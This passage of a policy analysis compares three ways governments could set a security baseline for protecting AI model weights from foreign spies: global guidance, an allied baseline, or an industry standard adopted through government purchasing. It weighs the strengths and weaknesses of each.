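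### Three ways to build a baseline

Governments could write global guidance, agree on a baseline among allies, or adopt a standard that industry has drafted.

| Design | Who would write it | Protection it could realistically ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global guidance | A UN or IAEA-style committee that includes rivals | General principles, and perhaps SL3 | Any major government could weaken or delay it |
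| Allied baseline | The United States and other countries that develop AI, make chips or host data centres | SL4, with SL5 for a few sites | It leaves out China and depends on American support |
| Industry standard adopted by governments | Developers, security researchers and standards bodies | Whatever developers can build, up to SL5 | Companies would influence their own costs |

Global guidance would reach the most countries. A government about to host its first large data centre could copy the text into its own rules, as many did with the nuclear guidance. But the guidance would be weak against spying, and Guterres's one-year deadline is unrealistic for a detailed text if drafting takes as long as it does at the IAEA, which needs at least two years.

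An allied baseline could require much more, because the members would mostly want to stop the same spies. It could also cover the foreign data centres where American companies keep copies of their weights. But Washington might lose interest in the baseline, or use it to favour American companies. In 2025 it abandoned its export controls on weights within months of issuing them.

An industry standard would be fastest, and a government could adopt it without passing a law. The American government, for example, could refuse to buy AI services from any developer whose weights are protected below SL4. This would be a condition of purchase, not the kind of regulation Trump opposes. Other governments could then put the same text in their own contracts. Developers know what they can build, but they also have a reason to resist the requirements that would cost them most, so governments should decide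 which models need each level and have someone else check the result.

The industry standard could supply the detailed text for an allied baseline, and its least sensitive parts could later go into global guidance. Starting with the global guidance would be riskier, because if rival states agreed on SL3 first, developers could tell their own governments that they already met the international standard and that requiring them to stop foreign spies as well was excessive.
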